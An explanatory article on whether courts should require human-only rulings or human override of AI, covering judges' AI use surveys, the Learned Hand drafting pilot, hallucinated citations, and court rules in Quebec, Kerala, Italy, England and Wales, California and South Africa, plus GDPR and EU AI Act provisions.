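# Human-only rulings and human override in courts that use AI

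## What a ruling without AI would mean

A court ruling settles a legal dispute, or one step in it, and binds the parties. Judges have long had help with rulings from law clerks who summarise the papers, staff lawyers who write research memos and publishers who index old decisions. In the past few years, courts in many countries have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for research, summaries and drafts. Some judges, lawyers and scholars want the law to keep AI out of some or all rulings. Others would accept AI as long as a person can always overrule it. Some people oppose any general ban, and some would assign each kind of case to humans or machines, depending on which decides it better.

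A human-only ruling is one in which the judge or other decision-maker used no AI to find the law, weigh the facts, reach the result or write the reasons. A human-only mandate is a legal rule that requires such rulings in all cases or in a specified class of cases. A human override is a weaker requirement that a person have the legal authority and practical ability to reject or replace what an AI system has proposed or decided. It is usually paired with a human fallback, meaning the staff, skills and procedures a court needs to keep deciding cases when the system is down or untrustworthy. How much a mandate would forbid depends on what goes into a ruling.

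### How a ruling is made

A judge first reads the claim, the reply to it, the attached documents, and any motions, which are requests for a particular order, such as one ending the case before trial. The judge then looks for the statutes that govern the dispute and for precedents, which are earlier decisions that the court must or may follow. The judge, or in some trials a jury, also decides what happened. The evidence usually conflicts, and the decision often depends on whether a witness seems believable.

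Applying the law to the facts sometimes leaves only one possible result, but often the judge has to decide what notice was "reasonable" or how much a ruined carpet was worth. The written reasons tell the losing side why it lost and give a higher court something to check. Writing them also tests the decision, since a judge who cannot justify the result in writing may change it. A court hearing an appeal mostly looks for errors of law and tends to accept the first judge's findings of fact, so a factual mistake is hard to undo, although some small-claims systems offer a fresh hearing.

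Many people who make rulings are not full-time judges. Arbitrators are private individuals whom the parties pay and agree to obey, and courts set their awards aside only on narrow grounds. Tribunal members decide disputes over benefits, immigration, tax or dismissal from a job, and some have no legal training. Practising lawyers sit as part-time judges or hearing officers, often on small claims and traffic cases, while still representing their own clients, and they may use their law firm's AI subscription for court work. A mandate that covered only "judges" would leave out many of the rulings that ordinary people receive.

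### Where AI comes in

The AI discussed here is mostly language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When asked to summarise court papers, it generates a likely continuation piece by piece. That basic process doesn't check the text against the facts, so the model can produce a citation with plausible party names and a plausible volume number whether or not the case exists.

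A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed US federal judges and published their comments in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). One judge's law clerk asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases in the memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified.

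Legal publishers reduce the problem by having the software search a database of real cases first, then generate an answer from what it finds, with links. This helps with invented cases but, as Jaitley and colleagues point out, does less to prevent the answer from describing a real case wrongly. Wu's Washington Post report, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, cites a 2024 Stanford University study that found legal AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies told Wu that their tools have improved significantly since, which is plausible because two years is a long time in this field.

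Judges who adopted the tools early use them at nearly every step. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, told Wu that he feeds the filings into an AI tool and immediately gets a timeline that would take a law clerk 30 to 45 minutes or more to prepare. He may also ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for the weak points in a plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, asks for the controlling authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, uses AI to check whether the law supports what the parties claim. All three draft some rulings or orders with AI, but they say they do so only after deciding how to rule.

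When AI helps with fact-finding, it can end up making part of the decision. Rodriguez described uploading all the evidence in a hypothetical age-discrimination suit and asking the AI for any statements that appear discriminatory. The judge still weighs those statements, but the software has selected them from volumes of testimony, and the judge may never consider a remark it left out. That would be a missed case, a term that covers both a precedent the AI failed to find and a dispute whose decisive feature it failed to notice. Links to sources offer little protection against this, because they lead only to material the answer includes.

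### One dispute, four arrangements

Suppose a tenant moves out and asks for her $1,800 deposit back. The landlord keeps $1,100 of it for a stained carpet and repainting. The local statute lets him do so only if he sends her an itemised list within 21 days. He posts one on day 19 to her old flat, even though she had texted him her new address. Her text is on page 14 of her exhibits.

Without AI, the judge, or the lawyer sitting as judge that day, reads the papers, looks up the statute, questions both parties, decides, and writes half a page of reasons. She may overlook page 14 too, especially with thirty other cases to hear, but the tenant is in the room and can bring it up.

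In an AI-assisted ruling, a person chooses the result and AI helps with research, summary, drafting or editing. Here the software gives the judge a timeline of the tenancy and a few precedents on what counts as sending a list. She holds the hearing, decides the case, has the software draft the order and corrects the draft. If the timeline omits the text message, she may still learn of it at the hearing.

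In an AI-first ruling, AI proposes or issues the result before any person has considered the case. In one version that keeps human approval, the software generates a ruling for the landlord because his list went out in time, and a judge reads it, checks what she has time to check, and signs or changes it. She has the same legal power as before, but she now starts from a finished ruling and has to look for page 14 with no particular reason to think it matters.

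In the other version, the system issues the judgment to both parties, and a judge reviews the dispute only if one of them appeals within the time allowed. To get that review, the tenant has to notice that the ruling ignored her message, realize that this could change the result, and decide that $1,100 is worth the trouble. Judges therefore review the cases in which somebody complains, which may not be the ones the software got wrong.

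### Three rights to a human decision

Lawyers often discuss these arrangements in terms of a right to a human decision, which is a person's claim to have a matter decided, or decided again, by a human. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had defined this right precisely. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the governments and bodies that have endorsed some version of it. The paper distinguishes three forms of the right.

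The mildest form is a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, includes such a right. Where it permits a wholly automated decision, the person affected may demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Under the automated arrangement, the tenant would have this right after losing.

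A right to opt out works earlier, by letting the tenant ask for a human judge before any system handles her claim. The White House's *human alternatives consideration and fallback*, a page archived from the Biden administration, set out such a choice "where appropriate" and added a human fallback for systems that fail or produce an error. The right doesn't help people who never learn about it, and it doesn't change the rulings of people who are content with the machine.

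Only a right to exclude machines entirely from a class of decisions comes near a human-only mandate, because only that right takes the choice away from the parties. It can be hard to tell from a law's text which form of right the legislature has chosen. The GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain wholly automated decisions, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that scholars and practitioners still dispute whether this is a right to object or a general prohibition.

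A ban on machine decisions would still allow AI-assisted rulings. If the law said that no machine may decide deposit disputes, a judge could read an AI summary, rely on AI research, sign an AI draft and still correctly say that a human had decided. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* treats the right to a human decision as another name for the right not to be subject to automated decision-making, and on that reading an AI-assisted ruling raises no issue. A human-only mandate goes further because it also governs what the human decider may use.

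*The right to human decision* warns that the distinction between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear, and that hybrids of the two will blur it further. In the federal survey, one judge asked whether text prediction counted as AI. Another used no AI tools but had a spouse who did and who shared the research with the judge.

A human-only mandate would bind judges but not litigants, who could still use AI to prepare their filings. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* reports an estimate that AI helped with 72% of the complaints that self-represented litigants (people who go to court without a lawyer) filed this year in Santa Clara County, California, and with 34% of those filed by attorneys. Neither figure is firm, because detection software gives widely divergent results. But even a judge who never uses AI will now often rule on arguments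 that AI wrote. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state recalls a document, which she believed a chatbot had written, that cited the law accurately but had no bearing on the case.

### How common AI already is

Any mandate would have to change habits that are already forming. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 active US federal judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Daniel Linna, who co-led the work, says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample.

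Just over 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work: 22.4% weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The other 38.4% had never used it. Using AI meant using at least one of twelve named products, six of them general chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT and six built for law, such as Westlaw's AI research tool.

When the researchers later asked about tasks, however, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had already reported using one of the products, three of them weekly. The researchers had deliberately left AI undefined. Perhaps the fifteen forgot, or do not think of an occasional Westlaw query as using AI. Either way, a rule that relied on judges to report their own use would have the same problem.

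The tasks judges use AI for matter more for a mandate than the headline figure does. Legal research was the most common, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, 4.5% used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% said they used it to make decisions. With 110 answers to that question, 1.8% is two judges. A ban on using AI to decide outcomes would therefore have affected very few of these chambers at the end of 2025, while a full human-only mandate, which covers research, would have affected roughly a third.

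Nearly four in five of the judges approached did not answer, and nobody knows whether AI enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to reply. The stated margin of error, plus or minus 9 percentage points, covers random sampling error but not this possible bias. Judges also had to guess at what their clerks do. Of those who responded, 39.8% said others in their chambers used AI for research, and several said they did not know. About a quarter had no official AI policy for their staff, although Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) had published guidelines for judges and their chambers ten months earlier in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*.

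### The Learned Hand pilots

Besides research tools, some courts now use software that drafts rulings. Early in 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, gave half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, a product from a start-up of the same name. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the software condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft tentative rulings in a judge's style, working from samples. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may release before the hearing so that the parties can argue against it.

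The pilot mainly covers civil motions, including motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements. It costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. Court officials say judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. Learned Hand said in its announcement that the product links its output to the case file and checks it several times. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported in May 2026 that the product combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the company had not yet published results from its tests for accuracy and bias.

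Whether this is AI-assisted or AI-first ruling depends on when the judge forms a view. Jessner, who is testing the product, says that she decides before she drafts. A judge who read the software's tentative ruling before forming a view would be working AI-first, with the same product and the same duty to review. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot feared that the draft would become the reference point for everything after it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. The parties could not tell whether the judge had formed a view first, because under state rules judges are only asked to consider disclosing their use of AI.

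It is unclear whether the court has used the product in live disputes. The Los Angeles Times reported that judges had started using it. The court later told CalMatters that it is testing the product on motions already decided, not in live cases, and that adoption is months if not years away, though the contract allows live testing. Elsewhere, staff attorneys in Riverside County use Learned Hand to draft research memos for judges in civil and probate cases, and the Michigan Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, including criminal ones. The company says trial courts in ten states also use it, and Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a much larger legal software firm, has bought the company.

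The Los Angeles contract also allows the product to be used in criminal cases, for motions to suppress evidence and petitions from people already convicted. The court has not used it for either. The court would not describe in detail to CalMatters the criteria it will use to decide whether the product is safe enough for those uses.

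## What courts and laws now require

Some rules on AI in the courts reserve the decision to a judge or another human, and others limit the tools that person may use while deciding. Reserving the decision to a human leaves AI-assisted rulings lawful, so a human-only mandate would have to restrict the tools.

Almost every court or legislature that has published anything on AI in courts has a rule on who makes the decisions. Chief Justice Richard Niall of the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, wants AI to be "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. Under the generative AI guidelines of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, everyone keeps effective access to a human judge and no output from generative AI (software that produces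 text or other content) is binding.

Rules on AI tools are also fairly common, but most are only advice. Kerala, a state in southern India, and Italy have binding rules that cover judges' work on cases, though neither amounts to a human-only mandate. Some courts have written no rules. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* counted 21 Canadian courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but only three courts said they had rules for their own law clerks.

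### Quebec

The strictest rules on AI tools come from Quebec. On 31 August 2026, the heads of its Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts jointly signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the analysis or order. They also should not use it to look up outside information that could sway the decision, unless the parties have had a chance to argue about that information.

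Judges may still use AI for a few secondary tasks. A judge may have AI build a chronology from facts she has already identified, write a strictly descriptive summary of a document or a witness's testimony, or find a passage in a specific document she gives it. She must check everything against the source. AI may also correct, rephrase or translate text she has already written, such as a speech or memo, but not a draft judgment. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* does not mention this limit. Judges are also asked, in a separate clause, to keep draft judgments and notes on pending cases out of AI tools altogether.

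In the deposit dispute, the Quebec judge could use AI to make a timeline only of events she had picked out herself, so she would first have to find the text message on page 14. A summary of the tenant's exhibits is harder to classify. The guidelines let AI report what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, but leave the judge to decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. That distinction looks difficult to maintain, because every summary leaves something out, and software that drops the text message has in effect treated it as irrelevant.

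A judge who followed all these guidelines would produce something very close to a human-only ruling, but judges do not have to follow them. The courts' announcement, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations. Their text is inconsistent, listing some uses of AI as "not recommended" and then saying that AI "must not" serve those same ends. The guidelines set no penalty and no duty to tell the parties. An optional checklist in the annex covers whether the judge worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of having done so, which is a sensible precaution against anchoring.

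The guidelines followed two incidents in which rulings relied on non-existent authorities. In March 2026, according to Global News, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, which prompted the courts to speed up their work on the guidelines. On 22 April the Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that had the same flaw. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) described an earlier trial in which some 20 of the court's judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not to decide cases. In the end 22 judges volunteered, about 11% of the bench, and they used the tools from December 2025 to March 2026 (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). Five months later the court signed guidelines that keep AI out of draft judgments. The guidelines provide for periodic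 review and list the possible arrival of secure court-owned tools as one reason to change them.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but objects that they list prohibitions without showing judges how to use AI safely. He thinks confining AI to neutral summaries wastes its main strength, which is spotting inconsistencies (Vernier, 2026, *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*). He would have preferred compulsory training before any use.

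The Canadian Judicial Council, whose guidelines cover federally appointed judges, has since moved some way towards his view. The second edition, published on 20 October 2026, sorts uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited, according to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026). A judge may use AI for a limited use if she verifies the result independently. Limited uses include looking for inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying the usual range of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. Prohibited uses include resolving questions of law or fact, assessing credibility and uploading court documents to tools outside the court's control.

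Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are subject to both the national and the provincial guidelines. Droit-inc finds that the two agree on the essentials, and they do agree on who decides cases. They differ on which tools judges may use. Under the national guidelines, a Superior Court judge may use machine translation for her draft reasons if the translation is checked, but under the provincial guidelines she should not.

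### Kerala and Italy

Kerala's High Court adopted an AI policy for the state's district courts in 2025. The policy forbids using AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances" (Bar and Bench, *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*). Judges and their staff may use only tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved, which rules out ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and may use each tool only for its intended purpose. Every court must record each use, naming the tool and describing how a person checked its output. Anyone who notices an error must report it to the principal district court, which passes it to the High Court's IT department.

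Kerala High Court's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* (2025) is looser on research than Quebec's text, but much more binding. A judge may use an approved case-law database that generates or summarises results with AI, provided that she verifies every citation. According to the policy's entry in a database at the University of the Andes in Colombia, it is mandatory and violations can lead to disciplinary action. However, it applies only to the district courts. Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, points out that the appellate judges who wrote the rules are not subject to them.

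Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's statute *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. This is the clearest rule discussed here on who decides, because it names the parts of a ruling one by one. But it does not stop software from proposing an answer on each part, so a judge who read an AI analysis of the evidence, agreed with it and signed the ruling would arguably have complied.

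Under Article 15, until the EU's AI Act applies in full, the Ministry of Justice authorises any AI system that the ordinary courts test or use, after consulting two national agencies. Iannone (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sull'IA*, doubts that this fits the constitution, since it lets the executive choose the tools of an independent judiciary and gives the judges' governing council no real part. She also doubts that the statute's categories are workable. For example, the ministry regulates AI for "organising" court services, which would seem to include software that assigns cases to judges or ranks them by urgency, but that software has to make legal classifications to do so.

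The governing council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura, issued recommendations on 8 October 2025. It accepts AI for database searches, summaries of legal writing, language revision, translation and, in simple matters, standard drafts that the judge then adapts. It excludes unauthorised general-purpose chatbots from judicial work. Iannone places case-law research between the accepted and excluded uses, because building a search query is technical help, but a system that picks out the "most relevant" precedents or suggests the prevailing interpretation can influence the judge's legal reasoning.

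### England and Wales, California and South Africa

The rules in England and Wales leave more to the judge. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes its approach as "cautious but positive". The statement commits to AI that supports judicial decision-making without replacing it, subject to testing and strict safeguards. It is addressed to the senior judges and officials who choose and pilot tools. Individual judges have separate guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, last revised in October 2025.

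According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance treats AI as potentially useful for summarising large bodies of text and for administrative work but warns against using it for legal research and analysis. The guidance gives English judges some of the same advice that Quebec's judges receive, in a friendlier tone. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) carries a statement in which Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, bases the arrangement on judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name.

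In California, Rule 10.430 of the Rules of Court requires a court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but for judges that policy need only cover work outside their role of deciding cases. A non-binding standard covers their use of AI in deciding cases, and it includes the request that they consider disclosure. Some private arbitrators in the state have a stricter rule. According to *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026), ADR Services, a company that supplies arbitrators, does not let them delegate factual findings, legal conclusions, credibility assessments or the drafting of awards to AI. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge affiliated with the company, wants courts to adopt similar principles.

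South Africa has a draft AI policy and some improvised case law. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that judges considered the draft at their conference in July 2026 and that a committee still has to finish it. The draft raised concerns about governance and data security, according to ITWeb. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last ...", and held that the author of a document is responsible for its accuracy in all respects.

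Without a policy, South African judges have taken different approaches to AI. In January 2025 Judge E Bezuidenhout heard an application that cited nine cases, only two of which existed. The judge asked ChatGPT about one of the other seven, and it replied that the case was real and relevant. The judge then called relying on AI for legal research "irresponsible and downright unprofessional". In August 2026, in *Absa Bank v Masina*, Judge J Wentzel-Thompson had to decide whether a bank had credited a borrower's manual payments on a Mercedes. The judge had ChatGPT reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, checked the reconciliation, disclosed all this in the judgment and ordered the borrower to return the car.

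The same act would have gone against the rules in several other places. Quebec's guidelines advise against AI analysis of contested facts. Kerala bans ChatGPT from its district courts, and the Italian council excludes unauthorised chatbots. The Canadian Judicial Council prohibits putting court documents into outside tools. But people make mistakes in arithmetic like reconciling two lists of payments, and the judge checked the work and told the parties. Rules on AI tools have to classify tasks in advance and can prohibit careful uses along with careless ones.

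### What general law adds

Some limits apply to courts even if they have no AI policy of their own. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI traces the idea to a French law of 1978.

Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by national legislation. The exception for legislation matters most for courts. A parliament could pass a statute allowing software to issue small-claims judgments, and Article 22 would then probably give the tenant safeguards such as human intervention after the judgment, but no right to a judge at the start. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply even to an AI-first ruling if a judge reads and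 signs it. However, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI notes that laws of this type vary in how much human involvement they require.

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, which means they are lawful but carry extra duties for the developer and the user. Iannone explains that Annex III, which lists these uses, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Software that drafts a tentative ruling from the case file would almost certainly qualify, but software for purely ancillary work, such as removing names from published judgments, does not. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human-driven activity.

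Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This makes human override a requirement of product law, but a judge with a heavy caseload may not use it.

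None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Italy's interim system of ministry permits lasts until the Act applies in full, so it will presumably last longer too.

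A constitution can also presuppose human judges without mentioning machines, as Kralik argues California's does. He reads Article VI, section 15, which covers eligibility, as making judges "persons" who must be members of the bar or former judges. Under the state's Code of Civil Procedure, judges "hear" cases and have a "duty" to decide them. He concludes that, for now, only humans can judge cases in California.

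That argument seems right for a fully automated court, because software cannot join the bar. It is weaker against AI drafting. A person who meets the eligibility rules, holds the hearing and signs an order drafted by the AI tool Learned Hand appears to have heard and decided the case. To rule out AI drafting, one would have to show that "decide" requires a judge to work through the reasons unaided, but Kralik cites no court that has read the word that way, and judges have long adopted their clerks' drafts.

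One ruling has already been annulled under ordinary law on delegation, without the need for an AI policy. In the Quebec arbitration annulled in April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan held that the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, could not hand his decision-making power to a third party, much less to a language model, according to *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Tribune. False citations exposed the use of AI in the award. If the cited cases had been real, the losing side would have had little reason to suspect it.

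### Disclosure and sanctions

Detection would be easier if judges had to say when they use AI, but few rules require it. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines say that judges generally need not disclose their individual use of AI, and give courts the duty to be transparent about the systems they deploy. Litigants often face stricter rules. Since November 2025, guidelines from Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail (2025), have required anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the tribunal to say so at the top of it. Italy's statute has a similar gap. Article 13 requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients in plain language about the AI they use, and Article 14 requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable, but Article 15, on judges, has no equivalent requirement.

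| Jurisdiction | Who must decide | What AI may do | Disclosure | Sanction | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | A judge | Descriptive summaries, chronologies of facts the judge has identified, searches within a given document, language help outside draft judgments | No duty | None | No |
| Kerala (district courts) | A judge | Approved tools for their intended purpose, with human checking | Internal record of every use | Disciplinary action | Yes |
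| Italy | A magistrate, on law, facts, evidence and orders | Uses that the Ministry of Justice authorises | No duty in Article 15 | None in Article 15 | Yes, by statute |
| England and Wales | A judge, with AI in support | Summaries and administrative work; advice against legal research | A matter for senior judges' AI arrangements | Personal responsibility for all material | No, guidance |
| California | A judge, under the constitution and code as Kralik reads them | Research and drafting, where the court permits AI | Judges should consider it | Correction on appeal; general judicial discipline | Constitution and code yes; standard for judges no |
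| South Africa | A judge, under *FJL v TGO* | Assistance that the judge checks | No settled rule; one judge volunteered it | No settled rule for judges | Policy still a draft |

### When the system is unavailable

Almost no rules cover AI outages. Quebec's guidelines and Italy's Article 15 don't address how a court should carry on if an AI tool fails. Kerala's policy requires staff to report errors, which helps with fixing the tool but doesn't cover what a judge should do with that day's hearings. The EU's oversight duty would let a person stop a faulty system, but the court would still need someone to do the system's work.

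The silence is understandable, because most of these texts treat AI as an optional extra, and a judge who loses it can go back to working as she did before. That assumption is weaker once a court depends on the tool. Kerala's trial courts have had to record witness testimony with Adalat.AI, a speech-to-text system, since 1 November 2025, according to Onmanorama's *All trial courts in Kerala to use AI tool for witness depositions* (2025). If there is technical trouble, the order allows a court to ask for approval to use another tool from the High Court's approved list. Onmanorama's account mentions no return to a typist or to the judge's own notes.

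## The case for human-only rulings

None of the binding rules described so far keeps AI out of rulings altogether. Quebec's rules come closest, but they are only advice. People who want the law to go further usually start from the claim that everyone should have a human judge, though few ask for a full human-only mandate. Some of their arguments are compatible with much AI assistance, while others count against even an AI summary of the evidence.

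### Being heard by a person

A person who loses a case may find the result easier to accept if a judge has listened to her. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, report on three hour-long focus groups held in 2025 with 12 UK judges, including five justices of the Supreme Court. One judge spoke of the catharsis of a trial, after which the loser can say that she had a fair hearing, understands why she lost and can move on. Another doubted that AI could ever provide this. The group was small and senior, with only one county court judge and no litigants, and judges have an obvious interest in believing that people need them.

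Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, Australia, thinks human beings should help resolve court claims and bring empathy to the task, because most claims involve human beings. In *The Legal Profession in Transition*, Bell (2026) also objects to the common assurance that there will be "a human in the loop", because it makes the human sound like a bit player. A speech on Law.asia cites James Allsop, a former chief justice of Australia's Federal Court, who similarly argued that people are loyal to the courts partly because a judge examines their dispute with care and recognises their dignity, not just because the results are accurate and consistent.

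In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) make the legal argument that human dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. In their view, a court dehumanises someone if it decides about her without hearing her, or without human judgement or empathy.

The case for human-only rulings also rests on accountability. A judge signs her ruling, the public can criticise her for it, and if it is bad enough, a disciplinary body can act against her. Software can't be held accountable in these ways, and its developer never took responsibility for the case.

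This argument is a strong objection to fully automating the deposit dispute, where the tenant gets a judgment without having spoken to anyone. It is a much weaker objection to a judge who has AI look up the statute and then listens to the tenant for twenty minutes. AI summaries fall somewhere between, because a judge who knows the tenant's exhibits only through a summary has delegated part of the listening. The argument therefore supports keeping AI away from the parties' evidence and submissions, but gives no reason to ban it from research or proofreading.

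The UK judges did not think every case needs a human hearing. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending somebody to prison or taking children into care. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, disagrees about small claims. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), she points out that people who bring such claims may depend heavily on the money, and says they should not have to give up a human decision. That seems right about the tenant, for whom $1,100 may be most of a month's rent.

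### What people think is fair

Researchers can test whether people feel less fairly treated by an AI system. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), an English-language article whose Polish title means "the right to be judged by a human", Farooqui relies on research into procedural justice, which finds that people care about being heard and respected as well as about winning. From this, Farooqui predicts that even an accurate AI judge would do badly on these measures because it can't listen.

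The most relevant experiment, by Fine and colleagues, concerns judges who use AI, rather than robot judges. Its 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied purely on their own expertise, according to Zhang and Xu's summary in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). This is some evidence that AI assistance reduces public trust in courts even if a human decides. But Zhang and Xu don't describe the study's design or the size of the effect, and with 1,800 people a fairly small difference can be statistically significant.

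Polling figures in the same survey suggest that the public objects mainly to AI making the decision. About 70% of the public supports AI in auxiliary roles, while only 2% has high trust in it for key decisions. Zhang and Xu cite two sources for these figures, so the questions and respondents may differ. They also report 35% trust in judicial decision-making, but their table describes this as trust in the judicial system, which may have nothing to do with AI.

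Attitudes may also change. One of the UK judges could imagine society accepting AI decisions after 15 years of AI deciding everything else. And people may want a human judge less if they have to wait for one. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, suggested that injured people might prefer AI to set their damages rather than wait two years for a similar figure from a judge. He thought this would be even more attractive if they could appeal to a human.

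A better test would compare real cases. Solovey and colleagues propose a randomised trial that measures litigants' satisfaction, their sense of fairness, and how often higher courts reverse the rulings. Some of the judges liked the idea, although one objection was that the trial would take 500 years to generate enough data. That objection is fair for reversals, which are rare, but within a few months a court could ask litigants how fairly it had treated them.

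### Fair-trial guarantees

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, contains a similar right and also requires the tribunal to be competent. Neither article explicitly requires the tribunal to be human.

Satterthwaite reads the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal as including access to a human judge. She also thinks that people entitled to choose a lawyer are entitled to a human lawyer. The UN Human Rights Committee considers the right to such a tribunal absolute, so if her reading is correct, a government could not make an exception for small claims or to clear a backlog. However, her report is not binding, and in it she mostly states this reading without deriving it from the treaties. Some of the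 judges she consulted did give reasons, saying that family cases require sensitivity and that only a human verdict can respect a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that AI cannot give a reasoned decision because it cannot reason, but this argument depends on a disputed view of what these systems do.

Farooqui makes a more legal argument. The European Court of Human Rights expects a court to genuinely consider the parties' arguments, and a court without people might struggle to show that it had. Article 6 also requires a tribunal "established by law", and it is unclear whether software could be one. Farooqui cites Marcin Górski, a legal scholar who argued in 2023 that an AI court could never be truly independent because it remains a tool of whoever designs and trains it. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet had to decide these questions.

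Supporters also point out, correctly, that the Convention's drafters took human judges for granted in 1950. That assumption does not by itself make human judges a requirement of Article 6. The drafters presumably took paper files for granted too, and nobody thinks that Article 6 requires paper. Supporters would have to show that a human judge contributes something to fairness. Zou and Lefley's argument from dignity is more promising because it tries to show this.

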